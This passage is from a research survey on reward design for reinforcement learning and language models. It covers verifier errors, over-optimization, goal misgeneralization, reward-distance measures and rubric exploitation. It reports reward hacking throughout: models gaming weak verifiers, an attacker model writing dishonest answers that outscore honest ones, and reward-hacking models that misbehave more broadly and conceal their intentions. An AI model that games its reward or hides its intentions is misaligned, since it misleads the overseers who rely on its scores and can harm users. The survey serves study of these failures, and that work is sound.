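Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the simpler case of a verifier that accepts or rejects whole answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). This falls when

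$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while *q* rises from 30% to 60%, the reward looks much better but correct answers fall from 42% to 36%.

To find out when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues take the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make each kind of answer more likely. Call it *s*_G for correct answers, *s*_H for accepted wrong ones and *s*_N for rejected ones. Then *q* grows if and only if

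$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts tend to lead to more of them. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. It can also be negative and stop the growth. In a simulation that began with *q* at 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. When *q* began at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

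They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it beforehand, so the result shows how far such a failure can go but not how common it is.

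A developer who sees only the verifier's decisions can't detect this. Correctness has no effect on training, so the complete training record would be the same if every accepted answer were right. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking losing correct answers. The proof assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

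### How bad could it get?

Losing some worms or getting long-winded medical advice is a limited harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent would do far worse with almost any fixed reward for outcomes. An agent that acts at random is harmless because it lacks the skill to do much damage. An agent that perfectly maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something worthless. To stay above a safety threshold *V*†, the reward must carry at least this many bits of information about the objective:

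$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here *p*_att is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. ε is roughly how well the world turns out when such an agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the objective. The divergence is between two coins that come up heads with probabilities *V*† and ε.

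The paper concludes that the required number of bits is impractically large, but whether it is depends on how small these quantities are. With a threshold of 0.5, an ε of 0.01 and a *p*_att of one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The paper's example of an agent that runs a company's software assumes that describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes.

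The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its world and finds the best policy, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalization within known groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real preferences have much more structure. The theorem shows how competence could become dangerous, but not that current training meets its conditions. The paper notes that researchers disagree considerably about how likely people are to unintentionally build an AI that pursues goals at odds with their own.

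### Stopping early and staying close

If too much training on a flawed reward causes trouble, the designer can stop sooner. Knowing when to stop requires tracking the objective during training, because the reward usually keeps rising even when the objective does not. The Scale AI researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as training succeeds.

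In their four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that it can't work in every case. It probably worked here because the model's own reading of the rubric was better than the weak verifier's. Stopping early also helps only if performance improves early in training. With the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat experiment, so the untrained model may have been the best one to keep.

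Developers can also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, with a weight λ. The ideal result of such training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

If the reward overrates one answer by 1 point, the trained model favours that answer over correctly scored ones 2.7 times as much as it should when the penalty weight λ is 1, and about 22,000 times as much when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the resulting loss on the objective and use it to explain why training with a weak penalty leads to reward hacking.

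A strong penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better objective score for the same distance from the start. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored appropriateness only when the model had practically stopped learning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under mild conditions, some combination of a reward and a limit on optimization does better than an uninformed policy, even if the reward carries very little information. But the proof gives no method for finding the right limit.

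Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that averaging *n* reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√*n* if their errors cancel out on average. That condition may be hard to meet, because the weak and strong verifiers in the Scale AI study made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, and averaging would not remove shared errors.

### Refreshing the reward

A reward that no longer tracks the objective can be updated during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the human expert whose judgement was the objective. Using that judgement at every step was too expensive, so a weaker grader supplied the training reward. In one method, they trained until the expert's scores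 began to fall, collected new feedback from the expert, updated the grader and continued training.

With a grader that never changed, the story writer achieved 8% of the gain it got from training on the expert's scores throughout. Updating the grader's rubric raised this to at most 35%, and required about one-fiftieth as many expert judgements as training on the expert's scores. Nearly all the improvement came from the first update. After that, the grader gave almost everything high marks, and rewording the rubric further helped little.

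Retraining the grader on the expert's written comments worked much better. It achieved about 80% of the full gain with as few as a twentieth of the judgements, and all of it with a third. For the experiment planner, a tenth of the judgements was enough for the full gain. When the grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the story writer began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, so the comments evidently contained information about the objective that was missing from the scores.

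This is the strongest evidence that a designer can keep a reward useful as the learner improves, but it comes from two tasks with only one or two runs per method. The approach also requires an expert who can still recognize good work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots, which new feedback from that evaluator would not reveal.

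Moya and colleagues bring in outside information by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Their correction makes the known errors less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would slow the rise in acceptance. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Digits are easy to check, but catching a wrong medical answer that satisfies a strong verifier would take a doctor's time.

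### Retiring the reward

The bird's designer has a simpler remedy if the reward makes up for a limit, which is to go back to the objective when the limit is gone. Sorg and colleagues' planning experiment supports this, since a bird that looked eight steps ahead did best with the plain reward for worms. People who want the reward to state the objective would also recommend using the objective as the reward for a capable learner.

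The timing of a change in reward matters. Forbes and colleagues' agents never recovered from losing their curiosity bonus halfway through training, so they apparently still needed it, while the switch from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards worked well in the study that Shang and colleagues cite. A schedule fixed in advance is therefore a poor way to decide when to change the reward. A designer could instead periodically train copies of the current learner on each reward and compare their scores on the objective, though this requires extra training runs.

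The bird's objective is easy to score because worms are easy to count. The developer of a model that gives medical advice usually can't score the objective and can only switch to a better proxy for it.

Changing the reward may also come too late. A planner like the bird acts differently at its next decision, but a language model has to unlearn behavior it learned from the old reward. Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so they had the expert check regularly instead of waiting for the stories to become obviously bad.

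## What the learner carries into new situations

A reward that works in training can also fail because the situation changes while the learner stays the same. Sometimes the reward is wrong in the new situation, as when Alice's robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example encounters lava. In other cases, called goal misgeneralization, the reward would still be right, but the agent has learned to pursue something else that happened to earn reward in training.

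A designer can tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by scoring the agent's new behaviour with the training reward. The agent still scores high if the reward is wrong, but low if it learned the wrong goal. The remedies differ too, because rewriting the reward won't fix an agent that was never pursuing it. A reward that differs from the objective may be wrong in new situations. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the agent more likely to learn a wrong goal.

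### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

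The agent learned to ignore the coin even though the reward was exactly the objective. As long as the coin lies at the wall, every reward for touching the coin is also a reward for reaching the wall, and changing the size of the reward does not separate the two. Changing the levels does separate them. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent ignored the coin much less often, and more randomization helped further. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after it continued learning in the changed levels without any reward information there.

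One correct reward produced two different mistakes in the original agent, so it is hard to say what goal the agent learned. To find out whether it was heading for the wall or simply to the right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests it was simply heading right. But the agent's critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

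Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum covers agents that pursue some reward *R*, and the right-hand sum covers policies *d* that need not pursue anything. η is the prior probability of each. If the agent earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the left-hand sum, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, comparing the sums gave a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed to a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position, and a 7% chance to one that had memorized a route and got lost when it started somewhere new. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger worlds.

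Another of their games is more relevant to rewards that differ from the objective. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

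Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals like this because they are simpler than the objective or offer more frequent success. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that limited agents often do better when such a substitute is used as their reward. The same properties that make a goal useful as a training reward therefore also make an agent likely to learn it in place of the objective. The agent began pursuing keys without a bonus for them, though a bonus would probably have strengthened the habit.

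### How much a correct reward leaves open

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the problem as feedback that is correct but incomplete, because several goals fit it equally well. In one of their experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no points. The researchers trained it in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had encountered worlds without monsters and did not make this mistake.

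An agent that can see its reward may still repeat learned behaviour in a new situation where that behaviour is penalised. In a three-dimensional world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could see its past rewards and could in principle have noticed the penalties.

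With language models, it can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But its developers had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle on either explanation. They also point out that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

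*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with a correct reward can still produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Its example is a mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in all the other mazes, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at a mouse that ignores the cheese.

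Suppose this mouse then moves to a place where the cheese is elsewhere in a share β of the mazes, and it loses more than *C* in each of these. Its average loss is then more than β*C*. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, the mouse looks almost perfect in training and then loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The CoinRun agents improved greatly with 2% of levels changed, so changing a small share of levels is sometimes enough.

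Their remedy is to keep choosing mazes where the mouse has the most regret, which is the gap between its return and the best return available there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program that picks the mazes moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a mouse within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in any mixture of those mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind produced fewer wrong goals than training on random mazes but did not eliminate them.

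The method assumes that the reward is also right in the rare mazes. If the reward adds terms to the objective, this training would make the agent pursue those terms everywhere as well. The choice of reward therefore matters more as designers get better at preventing wrong goals.

### Correct answers and lost accuracy

The same problem can occur in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. Afterward, the model answered as each character about half the time.

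They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because the model now nearly always answered as Alice. The original model had scored 65%, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer. Training on B instead made it answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A.

Shang and colleagues' equation for the growth of single outputs explains the result if we apply it to whole characters. A character becomes more common when it earns more reward than the model's average on the training tasks. The equation doesn't include how a character behaves outside training, so Alice's refusals become more common along with her correct answers. If two characters tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead, so which one becomes the model's usual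 character depends on what the model was like before it was rewarded.

Barzdukas and colleagues offer this deliberately artificial case as proof that such a failure is possible. They found the same pattern when they replaced the labels with two real sets of questions. In another version, they labelled tasks by year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those but left it performing poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on current tasks would always have a model that performed poorly on the next year's.

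### Rewards that move to another world

Sorg and colleagues tested rewards that depart from the objective directly. They also tried the Dark Room bird's reward, which includes a penalty for model error, in a world that has a fan instead of dark squares. On the fan's square, the bird's intended move fails 95% of the time. The fan blows away from the worm, but the bird's model treats its next position as independent of where the worm is, so it can't represent this wind. A bird rewarded only for worms keeps trying to move against the wind. The table gives the worms eaten per step.

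| Reward | Dark Room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the Windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |

In the Windy world, the Dark Room reward did only 3% worse than the reward found for that world and more than twice as well as the objective. The Windy reward did no worse in the Dark Room than the reward found there. So a reward can differ greatly from the objective and still work well in a world it wasn't tuned for.

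The bird builds a new model in the Windy world and plans with it, so it carries over no habits. The experiment therefore tests whether the reward is wrong in that world, but cannot show whether a learner would acquire a wrong goal. The two worlds also share the features that matter here, since each has a spot the bird can't model and a good route around it. If the worms were inside the dark squares, the same penalty would discourage the bird from fetching them. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary.

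### Rewards that move to another learner

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) varied the learner while keeping the task fixed. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' world with food and water, again scored by the number of steps on which the agent is fed. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

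They trained Q-learners on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the resulting agents met the objective, and repeated this with other discounts and learning rates. The rankings hardly agreed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the correlation between the rankings at discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, and no change of setting gave a correlation above 0.12. When they ranked 107 expert-written rewards under four different algorithms, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

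In the most extreme case, the same reward in the same world produced 232,055 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues chose this case because the gap was so large, which exaggerates the difference. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000. Only one pair of algorithms shared a best reward, and that reward was the objective itself.

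The researchers also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose a reward and an algorithm for this task. Nearly all added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, which the researchers defined as having tried and discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

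This definition of overfitting is broad, because a reward had three chances to fail and the required gap was only four fed steps in each 200-step episode. The researchers also replaced the experts' own settings with standard ones. Some cases are still striking. One participant rejected a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with a standard algorithm in favor of one that produced 1,031.

Many of the rewards were also wrong in some layouts. With 83% of the experts' rewards, an ideal learner did as well as it would with the objective when food and water were close together, but this fell to 47% when they were as far apart as possible. One expert's reward gave the agent 0.5 for each step when it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step, so after drinking it has a 73% chance of walking three squares to the food before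 it gets thirsty, but only a 39% chance of walking nine. With the food nine squares away, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry.

A reward fitted to one learner can evidently work in another environment that exposes the same weakness in that learner, but it is much less likely to suit a different learner.

### Goals that outlast their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt that removing a temporary teaching reward also removes its effects. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. Finally, they put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

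The agents chose systematically between objects in unfamiliar pairs. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The features of the first goal also kept some of their value after the second stage, when they no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the second goal's new feature much less than it would have otherwise. For example, an agent that already liked red would learn to care less about the shape of its new red goal.

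If teaching rewards behave in the same way, an agent may continue to prefer whatever earned it a bonus, even after the bonus is gone. A bonus for something that usually accompanies the objective may also stop the agent from learning the rest of the objective. Brown and Young did not test teaching rewards, and their agents were small networks in simple mazes. The preferences agents learn also don't follow in any obvious way from the reward. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

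None of these experiments trains agents on rewards that differ only in how far they depart from the objective and then tests those agents, without further learning, in changed situations. CoinRun would be a good place to do this. One group of agents could receive only the reward for the coin, while other groups also received a bonus. A few training levels should have the coin away from its usual place, since agents that never see this ignore the coin even without a bonus. A bonus for moving right would probably make matters worse, because it rewards running past the coin in those levels. A bonus for getting closer to the coin would probably help. Both bonuses make the reward depart from the objective, so the size of the departure may matter less than whether the bonus agrees with the objective when the competing goals require different actions.

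### When reward hacking spreads

In language models, a habit of exploiting the reward may spread to tasks where there is nothing to exploit. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to hack their rewards in training later misbehaved more broadly, and that how the training framed the hacks changed what carried over. Wang and colleagues describe such effects in their survey, including models that conceal their intentions and continue to do so after safety training. They suggest that by learning many shortcuts, a model comes to treat satisfying the evaluator as separate from doing the task.

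One way to change the framing is inoculation prompting, where developers add an instruction to the training prompts that openly requests the unwanted behaviour. This makes the model less likely to learn to behave that way when it isn't asked to. In separate work, Anthropic says that effective prompts are hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

These results concern rewards that differ from the objective by mistake. The model exploits a flaw in the reward, and it has probably learned from its pretraining text that people call this cheating. A designer who rewards an agent for opening boxes before there is any food isn't inviting it to cheat, and a bird in a grid has no concept of cheating that could carry over to other situations. The findings therefore count against careless rewards more than against deliberate ones. They suggest that a designer who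 gives a language model a reward meant to help it learn should explain the reward's purpose in the training prompt. These studies didn't test whether such an explanation would work, and an added reward term may still open up new ways to cheat.

### When a model writes the reward

A language model may know more than a designer about how to reward an unfamiliar task. *RF-Agent* had a language model write rewards for a new task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to lie on its back with its feet in the air. Robots trained on these rewards succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 12% for robots rewarded only for success. The task was new to the language model, but the robots were tested on the same task they trained on, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in other situations.

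Problems arise when the model misses something. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems in which language models write and revise rewards. In one task, scratching a patient's itch, a robot arm scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Some of these systems use a model that judges the robot from videos, where force is hard to see. When two of the researchers rated videos themselves, their judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple object handling, but only 0.36 for care tasks such as this one.

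Practice with more patients would not correct a reward that has no term for force. The robot could train on a thousand simulated patients without ever being penalised for pressing too hard, and the same policy would do more damage to a frailer patient and still score well. Moving the coin during training works in CoinRun because the reward there is correct wherever the coin is.

A language model trained on another model's reward may already share that model's blind spots. Suppose the learner and the judge both picked up an outdated drug dose from similar pretraining text. The judge marks the old dose as correct, so training makes the learner more likely to give it. Their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy until the error affects a patient. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards from AI judges pass on the judges' blind spots in this way. Their argument is plausible, but an experiment that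 varied how closely the judge and the learner were related would strengthen it.

Human experts can also overlook flaws in the rewards they write. In the same comparison of reward-writing systems, experts had written the benchmark's rewards for a humanoid robot that walks or crawls. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward.

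Checking a learned reward against more examples helps less than one might expect. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic sets of examples on which the reward looks that accurate and still produces a bad policy, mainly because training moves the learner toward behaviour that was rare in the examples. Evidence that can reveal errors the examples miss is more useful. A second model given the same video of the robot would probably miss the pressure on the patient's arm, while a cheap force sensor would detect it immediately.

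## Whether anyone can check a reward that does not state the objective

A force sensor checks what a trained robot does, but an outsider may also want to check the reward before anyone trains on it. If the reward is supposed to state the objective, the outsider can compare the two, and any difference is a mistake. For example, if the owner wants the kitchen clean, a cleaning robot's reward that leaves out the kitchen is wrong.

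A reward may differ from the objective deliberately, because the designer fitted it to a particular learner. The reward for neglected actions raised one bird's catch from 1 worm to 409, but only because it offset that bird's particular weaknesses. To tell whether such a reward would help, an outsider would need to know the learner, the environment and the training budget as well as the reward and the objective, and then predict the result of training. The case against fitted rewards is that the designer loses an easy check on training, which is whether the reward matches the objective.

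This case is weaker for language models, because their developers can seldom write down an objective to compare the reward with. When a reward matches the objective exactly, a more capable learner can't earn more reward by doing worse on the objective, but the match doesn't determine what the agent will do. The CoinRun agent's reward was exactly the objective, and the agent still ran past the coin.

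### How well people predict training from a reward

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested how much people can learn by reading a reward function. They showed 11 people with reinforcement learning experience a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes from a small version of the world with food and water, then asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions. When given only the functions, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than guessing. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the outcome.

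Participants did much better when they also saw a score for each reward, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares how the reward and the expert rank the same pairs of episodes. Without ties, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{pairs ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank them the other way round. If the person and the reward agree on the other five of six pairs, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when they had this score, and 95% when they also had a plot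 of the rankings.

This result gives some support for matching the reward to the objective, since rewards that ranked episodes the way the objective does usually trained better agents. But the "expert" ranking came from the objective itself, so it contained no human mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues also averaged results over three similar algorithms and many settings, which would hide a reward that suited only one of them.

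*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the coefficient to tune and learn rewards. A designer who does this needs a separate check, because the search will favour rewards that happen to fit the chosen episodes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the objective exists as a function, a computer can compare it with the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance named EPIC that requires no training. It begins by removing any potential-based shaping. For a step from state *s* to *s′* with action *a*, it replaces the reward *R* with

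$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here *m*(*s*) is the average reward for taking a random action in *s* and landing in a random state, and m̄ is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. If a designer has added a potential to the reward, the averages cancel it. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and convert it to a distance:

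$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, an added constant or a positive multiplier have a distance of 0. Opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and uncorrelated ones about 0.71.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between a reward and the objective limits how much an ideal learner can lose on the objective, if the distance is measured on a sample that covers the steps the learner will take. To show what can happen otherwise, they built a reward named Mirage for a maze. It equals the objective except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the true goal. On steps from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the objective was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the objective, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.6. On a broader sample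 that included steps from an expert, Mirage's distance was 0.40.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. It evaluates a learned reward outside the data used to train that reward, where the reward's values can be inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances between reward functions that take account of how the environment works. Suppose a robot's move succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt then has the same average as a reward of 1.25 for each success and nothing for a failure. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so switching from one to the other leaves a STARC distance unchanged, though it can change an EPIC distance. But if the floor becomes slippery and only half the moves succeed, the second reward averages 0.625 while the first still averages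 1. A STARC distance therefore applies only to the environment used to compute it.

The distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. If training moves an agent from policy π to π′ without lowering its reward, the damage is limited:

$$J_{\text{objective}}(\pi) - J_{\text{objective}}(\pi') \le U \cdot \text{range} \cdot d$$

Here *d* is the distance, *U* is a constant, and the range is the gap between the best and worst possible scores on the objective. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so if the distance is large, the damage must be large for some pair of policies.

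In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss on the objective, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, another distance between rewards. The STARC distance was less precise for a simulated robot arm, where it was estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, which should have had a distance of zero, and 1.71 for the reversed reward.

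### Why a helpful reward can look far away

None of these distances depends on the learner. In Sorg's fishing world, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1, yet the best reward for some lifespans favours worms and punishes fish. In a simplified version, an agent repeatedly chooses between eating a worm, eating a fish and doing neither, for rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The correlation with the objective is about −0.85, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.96. An outsider who saw this number would reject the reward, although a reward of this kind served the short-lived agent best.

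An EPIC distance of zero can be equally misleading. A potential of −0.1 for each move between the short-sighted bird and its worm leads the bird to the worm, while a potential of −1 per move leaves it hovering there without eating. Both rewards have an EPIC distance of zero from the objective because they differ from it only by a potential.

These distances are therefore poor tools for choosing a reward for a weak learner, but they are more useful as a warning about stronger ones. The lower bound for STARC means that when a reward is distant from the objective, some learner could always earn more of it by doing worse on the objective, even if the present learner never discovers how. The bird with improved sight, for example, would tour the grid instead of hunting. A designer who uses a distant reward should expect to replace it as the learner improves.

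### What a reader can see in code, rubrics and reward models

A reward written as code is the easiest kind to inspect, because a reader can see every quantity it uses and run it on any recorded behaviour. Someone who read the code for the robot that scratches a patient's itch could notice that it had no term for force.

Predicting whether reward code will train a good agent is much harder. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks before training. The best one trained an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst trained one that never succeeded. Experts might not have picked the best one, since Eureka's rewards often correlated only weakly with human-written ones and still worked better. A system named CARD uses a test that takes less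 computation than training an agent. It checks whether a new reward ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones. This can catch a reward that favors the wrong behavior, but not one that is too hard to learn from.

A rubric is easier for non-programmers to read, and the verdicts on its criteria show where an answer gained or lost points. But the reward also depends on how the program applies and combines those verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a system that scores answers to questions about images. It checks criteria with ordinary code where it can and uses a language model for the rest. The language model doesn't see the image, so it can't give an answer credit for something the answer left out. The paper notes that a consistent error in applying a rubric is only noise when developers evaluate a fixed set of answers, but during training it gives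 the model being trained an incentive to exploit the error.

The same system rescales the scores within each group of attempts to widen small differences. Suppose an answer scores 0.90 on an essential criterion, which is above the threshold. If all the other attempts also score 0.90, the system raises the score to 1. If the others score 0.99, the same answer gets 0.5. An answer with two such half scores on essential criteria earns no reward. This gives the learner a clearer signal, but a person with only the rubric and the answer can't work out the reward.

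A reward model is the least readable kind of reward, because it is a network that outputs a single number. An outsider can test it on examples or study its internal activity, but it has no list of terms to compare with the objective.

### Rubrics for questions the evidence cannot answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-written rubrics favour honest answers when the only honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Each of their 169 tasks has a short packet of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion. The answer must rely only on the packet, which can't support such a conclusion. Some packets contain too little evidence, some contradict the question's premise, and some include reliable sources that conflict. Each task also has a certificate listing what an honest answer must contain and which claims it must not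 make.

In the test, a language model gets the question and documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer, with neither labeled. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, then compares the attacker's answer with the certificate.

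Qin and colleagues count a rubric *r* as exploited if

$$J(a^*; r) \ge J(a_0; r) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

where *J* is the judge's score, *a*\* is the attacker's answer and *a*₀ is the honest one. A rubric is therefore safe from this attack if it gives the honest answer a higher score, however low both scores are.

One question asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so the honest answer was that they gave no basis for a probability. But a rubric by Claude Sonnet treated the lack of trials as evidence that the drug doesn't work, and awarded 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention. It awarded 15 more for avoiding uncertain language. The attacker answered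 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

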